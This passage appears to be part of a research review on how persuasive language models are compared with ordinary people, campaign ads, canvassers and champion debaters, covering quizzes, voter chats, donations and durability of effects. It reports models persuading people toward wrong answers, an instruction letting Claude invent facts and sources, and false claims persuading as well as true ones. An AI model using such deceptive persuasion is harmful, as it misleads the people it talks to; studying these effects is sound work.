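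OpenAI's lower percentile isn't directly comparable to the 98th and 99th percentiles in Zurich, because the two groups calculated different things. The Zurich percentile is the share of users whose average success rate was below the AI's. OpenAI's is the probability that a random AI reply scores higher than a random human reply. Suppose that every user's replies average 3 points, the AI's average 4, and individual replies vary around those averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The AI's average is then higher than 100% of users' averages, but a random AI reply beats a random human reply only about 76% of the time. The same model could therefore be at the 99th percentile by the Zurich measure and the 85th by OpenAI's.

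OpenAI's human baseline was also stronger, because it consisted of replies selected for being persuasive, while the Zurich baseline included every direct reply. OpenAI's raters judged how persuasive an argument seemed, which is easier to measure than whether it changed the original poster's mind. A rater may admire a well-organised essay that would not persuade the poster, or dismiss a story that matches the poster's own experience.

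OpenAI soon dropped the test. Its *GPT-4.5 system card*, published two days after the deep research results, no longer listed it. The company said it was rethinking how to assess persuasion, because the real risks also depend on how people personalise messages, distribute them and repeat them over time. By July 2026, the introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) named cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement as risk areas, but not persuasion. The published scores on the forum's archive therefore come from models that are almost two years old.

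## Do language models persuade better than ordinary people and campaign messages?

On Reddit, the bots and the human commenters answered different posts, and nobody paid the humans to try hard. A controlled experiment can avoid both problems by randomly assigning participants to a model or a human persuader and paying the humans for each success. In such experiments, models roughly matched people in 2024 and have often beaten them since. But the human persuaders were rarely professionals, and some wrote far less than the model did.

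### Written arguments in 2024

In April 2024, Anthropic published an early comparison, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Three participants wrote arguments for each of 56 claims, on subjects such as online content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. Each argument had to be about 250 words long, and the writers knew that the most persuasive of them would win a bonus. Several versions of Claude wrote arguments of the same length for the same claims. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument in favour of it, and then rated their support again.

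The human arguments raised support the most, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, was not statistically significant. Newer versions of Claude were more persuasive than older ones of the same class. Anthropic had picked subjects on which few people hold firm views, so persuading people was easier than it would be for a campaigner arguing about gun control.

Claude's score was an average over four instructions, which probably understates how persuasive it can be, since someone who wanted to persuade people would use whichever instruction worked best. The most effective one allowed Claude to invent facts and sources. Reasoning and evidence worked better than rhetoric and emotion.

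Anthropic also tried using models as judges in place of human readers, but the models' scores did not correlate well with the human ratings. This is a problem for the idea that a model could practise on simulated people, because it would have been trained on scores that were often wrong about what persuades humans.

### Debates against GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) recruited 900 people to debate online against either another person or GPT-4. The debates followed a simplified competitive debating format, and participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after. In some debates, the opponent received personal information about the participant.

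When GPT-4 had that information, it was more persuasive than its human opponent in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. If 40% of all cases had been ties, for example, GPT-4 would have been more persuasive in about 39% of all cases and the human in about 21%.

The other result is an 81.2% rise in the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate, compared with debating a human who had no personal information. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose 30% of people who debate a human end up agreeing more with their opponent. The odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43, and raising them by 81.2% gives 0.78, which is a probability of 44%. In this example, the 81.2% rise in the odds would mean that GPT-4 persuades 14 more people in every hundred than a human does. The 95% confidence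 interval for the rise runs from 26% to 161%, so the 44% could be anything from 35% to 53%.

The 64.4% and the 81.2% express the same result, because odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4%.

GPT-4's odds were 48.7% higher with personal information than without it, according to Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026). Since its odds with the information were 81.2% higher than a human's, this implies that its odds without the information were about 22% higher than a human's (1.812 / 1.487 = 1.22). Chance could easily produce a 22% gap in groups this small.

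The original article reported a statistically significant gap between the two versions of GPT-4 (P = 0.04). The researchers then found a calculation error, and the correct value is 0.07, so they no longer conclude that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. GPT-4's lead over human opponents stands, but some or all of it may come from the model's general ability to argue.

Other experiments also found little benefit from personal information. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no advantage in tailoring GPT-4's political messages to the reader. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

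### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders. (The paper first appeared with Philipp Schoenegger as lead author, and many people cite it under his name.) In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each, either alone or while chatting with Claude or a human persuader. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

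Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points for right answers and 10.3 for wrong ones. But many quiz takers would have chosen those answers without being persuaded, so it is more useful to compare their accuracy with that of people who took the quiz alone.

| Persuader | Correct answers | Change from taking the quiz alone |
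|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | – |
| Claude, arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Human, arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude, arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human, arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

People earned money for correct answers, so Claude raised their earnings when it was truthful and lowered them when it was deceptive, in both cases by more than the human persuaders did. In a quiz with equal amounts of truthful and deceptive persuasion, the two effects would nearly cancel out, and accuracy with Claude would average about 69%, compared with 70% for people who had no help.

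People already got 70% of the answers right on their own, so a truthful persuader could raise their score by at most 30 points, while a deceptive one could lower it by as much as 70. Claude's larger lead in deception therefore doesn't mean that it is better at lying than at explaining.

In a follow-up experiment, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was significantly more persuasive than people only when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers then followed its advice 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for human persuaders. This comparison is weaker than the first because the researchers reused the results of the earlier human persuaders instead of randomly assigning new ones.

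Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points at the start of the quiz to about 4 by the tenth question. The humans stayed as persuasive as they were at the start. Most of Claude's decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Rejecting a human's false argument barely changed how often they followed that person afterwards.

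This suggests that results from a single short conversation can overstate how well a model would persuade someone it deals with repeatedly. However, Claude had to argue for wrong answers about half the time in this experiment. A persuader who could choose when to lie might have kept people's trust for longer by lying less often.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and the human persuaders wrote 14. Claude also used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "definitely", and quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. The researchers didn't vary the wording at random, so something else may have made Claude convincing.

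### Voters and campaign advertisements

Political campaigns are more interested in how a model compares with an advertisement than with a stranger in a chat window. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had voters talk to a model that argued for a leading candidate in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They ran a further experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. According to the summary in *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (2026), the conversations changed candidate preferences by more than video advertisements typically do.

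The comparison with advertisements was indirect. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that Lin and colleagues took their figures for advertisements from earlier experiments, which had different participants and settings. Those participants may have been easier or harder to persuade than the ones who talked to the models.

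In August 2025, as part of an experiment with 12,988 Americans, Chen and colleagues compared conversations with language models to a campaign video. Both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower college fees that a state's residents pay. One group chatted with a model, another watched a human advocate in the campaign video, and a control group watched a video unrelated to politics. The chats raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the campaign video raised it by 13.5. Each of the four models had a larger effect than the campaign video, ranging from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. In an earlier study, members of the same team had found no significant difference between an older version of Claude and campaign advertisements.

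In the same experiment, the models also argued against a higher minimum wage. A technical fault replaced the campaign video with a blank page, so the researchers compared the models with an advertisement from their earlier study instead. After they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, the advertisement's effect was 5.9 points and the models' was 13.6. This comparison is indirect, like the one with Lin and colleagues' voters, but the settings compared here were much more alike.

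Even the direct comparison was between a short video and a longer, interactive chat. The campaign video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, which is roughly 75 to 150 words at an ordinary speaking pace. In a typical seven-turn chat, the model wrote 614 words and the participant wrote 68. The models therefore used at least four times as many words as the video, and they could answer objections. The advocate in the video might have done just as well in a seven-turn conversation. The result is more useful as a comparison of a chat with an advertisement than of a model with a person, provided that people finish both. Outside a paid study, an advertisement can reach millions of people who would never agree to discuss tuition fees with a chatbot.

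In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models on another 6,157 people, without a human comparison. In both experiments, they told some models simply to persuade and others to persuade by giving information. Another team had already found that the second instruction made models more persuasive. The table gives the effects in the November experiment, in percentage points.

| Model | Told to persuade | Told to persuade with information |
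|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The drop for GPT-5 is more convincing because GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information instruction in August, with an effect of 12.7 points instead of 17.1.

This is consistent with the conspiracy experiments, in which GPT-4 had little effect when forbidden to use facts. Here the models could use facts under either instruction, and only the emphasis changed. GPT-5 may have done worse because the information instruction led it to make less use of another tactic that worked. When told only to persuade, it often urged people to act, for example by calling their representative, and opinions changed more in conversations with such appeals. But the appeals may not have caused the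 change, since a model may be more likely to suggest action to someone whose opinion is already changing.

### Appeals for donations

Most of these experiments measured opinions, which people can change without giving anything up. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations, though very small ones. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans saw six social media posts asking for money for six cancer charities. They divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves, without knowing who had written the posts. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. In the first experiment, the human writers were 16 students and graduates with training in behavioural science. In the second, they were 164 members of the public, who wrote their tailored posts for people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes.

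In the first experiment, the average GPT-4.5 post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human post received 12.7%. In the second, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. The average GPT-4.5 post therefore received about 0.15 cents more than the average human post in the first experiment and about 0.28 cents more in the second.

No post could be longer than 280 characters, so GPT-4.5 couldn't win by writing much more. The small lead here is better evidence of good writing than the larger leads in the quiz and the immigration experiment, where the models wrote much more than people did. But all six charities were competing for the same 10 cents, so GPT-4.5's posts may have drawn money away from the other charities without making anyone more generous.

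The experiments also tested posts tailored to a reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity. These brought in significantly more money than generic posts in the second experiment but not in the first.

### Why a meta-analysis found no difference

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled the results of experiments that had directly compared models with people. Seven studies met their criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. The studies used different scales, so the researchers converted each result into standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals differ from one another:

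g = (model's average − human average) / standard deviation

They also applied a small correction for sample size. The pooled g was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). On a 0-to-100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, this would put models half a point ahead of people, with a plausible range from about 1 point behind to 2 points ahead.

The average came out near zero partly because many of the models were old. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the search for studies ended on 22 May 2025, so the average does not include the voter dialogues, the immigration experiment or the donation appeals. The results also varied a lot, with models ahead in some settings and behind in others. An estimated 76% of this variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance.

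Hölbling and colleagues looked at three features that might explain the variation between studies: model family, subject, and whether people had a conversation or read a single message. None made a significant difference by itself, but an analysis that combined them explained about 82% of the variation. Compared with human persuaders, models did 0.49 standard deviations better in conversations than in single messages. They also did better on health than on politics, and GPT-4 models did better than Claude.

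The combined analysis is weak evidence. It fits six numbers to only 12 results, and the researchers warn that a formula this flexible can fit well by chance. Some of its implications are also hard to believe. After adjusting for the other features, GPT-3 comes out as more persuasive than GPT-4. The analysis also predicts that Claude would do slightly worse than people in an interactive quiz (0.44 − 0.27 − 0.24 = −0.07), but Claude did clearly better than people in the only quiz in the data.

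Other studies give mixed evidence on whether conversation makes a model more persuasive, though it plausibly helps because the model can respond to what a person has just said. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction, and in the later conspiracy experiment a single message had most of the effect of a full dialogue. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises an older meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with various kinds of AI. The meta-analysis found that AI and people were about equally good at changing attitudes. AI was better than people at changing behaviour through one-way messages, but not through two-way conversations.

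### How good were the human persuaders?

A model's lead depends on who it is compared with. In the first donation experiment, GPT-4.5's posts led those of writers with academic training by 1.5 percentage points. In the second, the same GPT-4.5 posts led those of members of the public by 2.8 points. The second experiment also had different readers, so the change of writers may not explain the whole increase.

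The human persuaders in the quiz were also at a disadvantage because the rules banned them from searching the web, while Claude could draw on everything it had absorbed in training. Someone who knows nothing about a subject may not be able to write more than 14 words defending an answer. Giving the human persuaders a page of notes, or enough time to write 70 words, would help show how much of Claude's lead came from knowledge and typing speed.

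Dönmez and Falenska's *I understand your perspective* set a higher standard for the human side by using r/ChangeMyView comments that had won deltas for changing the poster's mind. Three fairly weak models, including GPT-3.5, answered the same posts, and paid raters judged the model's argument more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of cases. But as in OpenAI's tests on the same forum, the raters were guessing what would persuade someone else. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the poster, which was uncommon in the human comments.

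Ordinary people are still a reasonable benchmark for some purposes. A campaign deciding whether to replace volunteers with a chatbot needs to know how the two compare. Ordinary people are also a fair benchmark for the weak reading of the argument about practice, which requires only that a model persuade as well as a competent person. Adults have spent their lives trying to persuade relatives, friends and colleagues. When post-trained chatbots with no known practice at persuasion match or beat them, this is evidence that a model doesn't need a lifetime of everyday persuasion to reach that level.

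A model's win over ordinary people is much weaker evidence of how it compares with the best human persuaders. In the earlier example of the driving charge, a model moved opinion by 9 points and a human campaigner by 6. An experienced canvasser might move it by 7 points or by 20, and the model's 3-point lead over the campaigner doesn't show which is more likely. Researchers have to test models against people trained in persuasion to find out.

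## Do they beat experts who have practised, and why?

Between October 2025 and May 2026, four experiments compared language models with champion debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees and found that the AI was more persuasive than every group of people. Some of these people had far more practice than others, so the results also suggest how much practice helped them.

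### How the experiments worked

The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy proposals, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and returning the Parthenon Marbles. Each persuadee answered three questions about one proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the answers. The persuadee then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who argued for the proposal, and afterwards answered the same questions again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. The researchers didn't tell persuadees whether their partner was a person.

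The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers instructed them all to persuade by providing information, because this approach had worked best in earlier trials on people.

The researchers looked for good amateur persuaders by running a three-week tournament in which 1,154 members of the public held 9,475 conversations, and they invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted for the ten proposals they expected to argue best. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm.

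The table gives each group's effect compared with the control group, in percentage points. Every group except the random members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Practice and preparation | Pay | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | £12 an hour, and £10 extra for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 conversations in the tournament, 4 days' notice | £24 an hour, plus about £8 a conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
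| 19 canvassers | A median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, 7 days' notice | £140 an hour | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | An average of 8.9 years of competition, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 a conversation | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | All of the above, about 20 conversations in the first experiment, and 8 hours of coaching | £30 an hour, plus about £10 a conversation | 9.7 | 4.1 |

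The AI's effect was about 13 points. Its lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, while the other leads use the AI's average across all three experiments. When the researchers compared the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, its lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

An average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. The best was a coached debater at 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in those experiments. Because a few good conversations may be luck, the method pulls each person's result towards the group average, which could hide a real outlier. But without that adjustment, only 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, when chance would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.

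The AI also led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who disagreed with the proposal at the start. The lead was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th.

### Did practice help the human persuaders?

The canvassers had held thousands of conversations with strangers, many more than the tournament winners, yet the two groups did about equally well. The 0.3-point gap between them could easily be chance. This suggests that persuasion doesn't depend mainly on experience with people. Both groups beat the random members of the public by more than 2 points, but this could reflect selection, better pay or advance notice as well as practice.

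The debaters, who train mostly to assemble evidence quickly and win policy arguments, did better than either group. They were also paid to research the proposals beforehand and had picked the ones they liked. The ranking of the human groups therefore seems to depend more on how well they could supply relevant facts than on how many people they had talked to.

The coaching tested practice more directly, because it gave the debaters feedback on their own attempts. In two four-hour sessions, they could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee, and pick any point in a transcript to see what the AI would have written there. Before the coaching, they had received no feedback on how persuasive they were. The tournament winners had learned only whether they had advanced to the next round.

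After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The data are compatible with no benefit, but also with a gain of 2 points, a third of the original gap. No uncoached debaters returned for comparison, so any gain could have come from repeating the task rather than from the coaching.

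Eight hours is a short time to learn a skill, and the feedback was less useful than it sounds. Suppose the change in a persuadee's rating varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of a debater's 20 conversations then has a standard error of 20 / √20, or about 4.5 points. A debater who tried a new tactic that added 2 points could not have distinguished that effect from chance. They would need hundreds of measured conversations with and without the tactic to be reasonably sure it worked, and few people get feedback like that. Even the canvassers, who learn quickly whether someone will donate, don't learn how much they changed the mind of someone who says no.

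The canvassers also normally speak to people, so much of what they have learned about tone, timing and facial expressions is useless in a chat window. Few if any of their 10,000 conversations were by text, so they are weak evidence that practice at text persuasion doesn't help. They are better evidence that practice in one kind of persuasion does not carry over well to another. A model trained on text conversations might have similar trouble persuading people in speech.

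The chat software may also have slowed people down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so a debater who had spent eight hours on research couldn't paste in a prepared paragraph. People also couldn't type while waiting for the other person's reply. The debaters may have learned from the AI's example to give more information, but they had little way to do it. A campaign worker with a folder of good answers would be less restricted.

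These objections weaken the case that practice is useless to people, but they don't explain how a model with no known practice at these conversations did better than people who had some. Tiredness doesn't explain it either, because the human persuaders did not get worse over their series of conversations.

### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI's lead came from how much text it could produce in a given time, so in the second experiment they added a version that waited about 92 seconds before replying and averaged about 51 words per reply.

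Models are bad at keeping to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the limit every day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of conversations already completed, the next day's limit was

(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

Suppose the debaters average 54 words and the model has averaged 64 over the first half of the experiment. The new limit is (54 − 0.5 × 64) / 0.5, or 44 words, which brings the model's final average down to the debaters' 54 if it complies. Individual messages could still be much longer or shorter.

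The AI's whole lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write briefly and slowly. The estimated difference between this constrained AI and the debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The ordinary AI beat the constrained version by 4.2 points, almost exactly its lead over the coached debaters.

The people being persuaded also rated their partners after each conversation. Slowing and shortening the AI's replies lowered its ratings by about 12 points each for strength of argument and how much people had learned, and by about half as much for how well people felt understood and how much they enjoyed the chat. This suggests that the longer replies worked mainly by being more informative, although people may find it hard to rate these qualities separately.

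The test changed the speed and length of the AI's replies together, so it can't show which mattered more. Length seems more likely, because waiting an extra 90 seconds doesn't reduce the information a reader gets. But slow replies may lose the reader's attention, and fewer of them fit into a conversation with a time limit. Testing two more versions of the AI, one with slow, long replies and one with quick, short replies, would separate the effects of speed and length.

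### Is it the number of facts?

Hackenburg and colleagues proposed that the longer replies were more persuasive because they contained more facts. They used an automated system to measure claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The ordinary AI made about 37 claims and the constrained version about 12. After coaching, the debaters made 1.6 more claims than before, a 54% rise, which implies that they went from about 3 to about 4.6.

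Claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect across the human groups and AI versions (R² = 0.89), and the fit was about as good among humans alone and among AI versions alone. The effect rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 adds about as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40.

The debaters made about 3 claims before coaching and had an effect of 8.3 points, while the AI made 37 and had an effect of 13.9 in the first two experiments. Going from 3 claims to 37 takes about 3.6 doublings, so if every doubling adds the same amount, each would add roughly 1.5 points. Coaching raised the debaters from 3 claims to 4.6, which is 0.6 of a doubling and should have added about 1 point, as the researchers measured. On this account, coaching helped a little by getting people to include more facts, and it could not have helped much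 more unless they typed faster.

The constrained AI fits this pattern less well. With 12 claims, it should have had an effect of about 11.4 points and beaten the coached debaters by about 2. Instead it tied with them, though it made more than twice as many claims in slightly shorter messages. So the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. A fact may persuade less when there is no room to explain why it matters, or the debaters may have made better use of the few facts they had. In an analysis that included the constrained AI, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.07).

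The 89% also describes averages for a small number of groups, so it doesn't mean that the number of claims explains 89% of why one person changed their mind and another didn't. The researchers also didn't vary the number of claims by itself. Groups that made more claims generally wrote more words, and may also have seemed more expert or more committed.

The fit was weaker when the researchers counted only accurate claims. If people were weighing the evidence carefully, accurate claims should predict persuasion at least as well as false ones. But someone in a 14-minute chat can rarely check a statistic about the pension system, so a false one may work just as well. Similarly, in experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one, even though it was free to lie. Text that appears informative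 seems to persuade people, and its accuracy matters less than one would hope.

Models also said more than people in other comparisons. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), persuaders decided which facts to disclose to another player. OpenAI's o3 disclosed about four facts per game, while human persuaders disclosed fewer than two. In an experiment on lifestyle choices, described in UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. It also offered more practical help, such as naming vegan brands, while the human persuaders were better at asking questions to learn about the other person.

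Newer models may be making even more factual claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made 2.01 fact-checkable claims per message, compared with 0.70 in a 2025 study that used the same persuasion instruction. The most obvious reason for the increase is that the later study used a newer model, but nobody compared the two models under the same conditions. If making more claims does make a model more persuasive, models could become more persuasive by knowing more and writing more densely, without more practice on people.

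### Volume or skill?

One interpretation of these results is that the AI wins by writing more, rather than through any special gift for persuasion. A debater with a team of researchers and fast typists might do equally well, which would make "superhuman persuasion" a misleading description of the AI's lead. The lead would still matter in practice, because a campaign that can't give every canvasser a research team can still give every voter a chatbot.

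Without its advantages in speed and length, a model with no known practice at these conversations still tied with the coached debaters, who were champions and had prepared for weeks. Its short messages were about as persuasive as theirs. This tie supports the weak reading of the argument about practice better than the AI's outright win does, because the win could have come entirely from typing speed.

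Both readings can be true. Throughput explains why the AI beat the experts, and the tie shows that it had reached roughly their level without that advantage. But writing 50 words at a time may leave little room for skill. Within each human group, individuals differed very little in persuasiveness, with a typical standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the task doesn't separate great persuaders from ordinary ones, equalling an expert at it is weaker evidence of skill.

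The constrained AI also kept its broad knowledge, which it used to make more claims than the debaters in the same amount of text. It was a post-trained chatbot, and the researchers had chosen its instruction using results from real people. The tie is therefore good evidence that a model can equal experts without having practised on people for long itself, but it doesn't show that pretraining was enough.

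Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might persuade better than the groups they tested, as might a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) places AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in general. Linch gives more weight to how rarely large effects have appeared outside studies than to results from contrived conversations.

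### Do people argue less with an AI?

An AI may also have an advantage because of how people treat it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued against each participant's initial view on a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

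In pilot studies, people said an AI is harder to persuade than a person. Many thought it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind, so they put less effort into counterarguments and become more open to what it says. This advantage requires no skill from the model, and a human persuader could get it by pretending to be a chatbot.

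Persuadees may have guessed that they were talking to an AI, which could have contributed to its lead over the debaters. The researchers didn't tell them what they were talking to, but a 294-word reply that appears in under a second is an obvious clue. When the AI wrote briefly and slowly, people rated it 7.5 points more human-like. It was also less persuasive, and some of that loss might have come from people arguing back as they would with a person, rather than from the smaller amount of information. The researchers didn't ask persuadees whether they thought their partner was an AI, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones.

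The effect did not appear in Boissin and colleagues' conspiracy experiment, where the 955 participants were persuaded just as much when they thought the AI was a human expert, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. People may defend a casual preference about exercise differently from a belief they have collected evidence for. They may also argue less with anyone they think is an expert, which would make the human label in that experiment different from the one in Tomaino's.

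### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations instead of opinions. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had worked for the charity Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. In that time, the firm's team raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 per donor. After talking to a canvasser or an AI, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

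The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had done best in the earlier experiments. The researchers told it to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve, rather than as much information as possible. Earlier research had found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their opinions.

Compared with a control group that discussed something else, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers by 6.4 pence. The researchers describe the AI as nearly three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from almost nothing to 12.8 pence. The AI's 10.8-pence lead is a more reliable figure, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.4 to 15.1 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

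Persuadees rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion methods the researchers asked about, including six it had not been told to use. The gap was largest for helping people plan how they would act. Persuadees also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. These ratings are some evidence against the idea that the AI can only recite facts, but people who enjoyed a conversation, or had just given money because of it, may have rated everything about their partner more generously. The experiment also did not include a constrained AI, so it can't show how much of the AI's lead came from throughput.

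Only a fraction of a pound was at stake, and Linch points out that people may decide differently when the sum is larger. The money was also a bonus that participants had only just received, and nobody had to hand over bank details or commit to giving every month. The canvassers' experience may matter more when people have a real reason to refuse. Still, the result shows that the AI's advantage extends from opinions to small actions.

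### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited all the persuadees back, a median of 10 months after the first two experiments and about 5 months after the other two. On the policy proposals, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. About 15% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the human persuaders' effect, and the AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Persuadees from the donation experiment received another £1 to divide, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

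This decline is much steeper than in the 2024 conspiracy experiment, where the effect had not changed significantly after two months. The longer gap may explain some of the difference. The topics may matter too, because people keep hearing about immigration and pensions from other sources, while someone who has stopped believing the moon landings were faked may never discuss them again.

This fading would matter little to a campaign that reaches voters the day before an election. A campaign seeking lasting support would probably have to talk to people repeatedly. The experiments don't show whether a second or third conversation on the same subject would restore the effect, add to it or start to annoy people.

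## Can they also deceive, negotiate and read other minds?

Besides persuasion, researchers have tested whether language models can work out what somebody believes, mislead people, pass as human and negotiate. Models do well at much of this too, but many of the tests are written puzzles or games between models, so the results are harder to compare with human skill than the persuasion results.

### False beliefs

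Psychologists call the ability to track what other people think, want and know "theory of mind". They often test it in children with a story in which a character believes something false. To answer questions about the story correctly, a child has to separate what the character believes from what the child knows to be true.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave 11 language models stories like this one. Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two sentences. In one, Sam opens the bag and sees what is in it, so the right answer is popcorn. In the other, she has not opened the bag and calls a friend to say what she has just found, so the right answer is chocolate.

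A model could get this right with a trick, such as repeating the label whenever a character has read it. Kosinski therefore added three control stories, in which Sam looks inside first, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her the truth. He also wrote a second version of all four stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped. To solve the task, a model had to complete all 16 sentences correctly. A model guessing between the two words would do this about once in 65,000 attempts. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 such tasks, about as many as six-year-olds had in earlier studies. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and the oldest models solved none.

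*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used a wider set of tests and compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising false beliefs, irony, hints and misdirection, but worse at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 understood that Jill would be hurt, but when the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that it couldn't tell from the story. When they asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, it was right every time. Its low score therefore seems to come from caution, possibly a product of post-training, rather than from a failure to understand Lisa.

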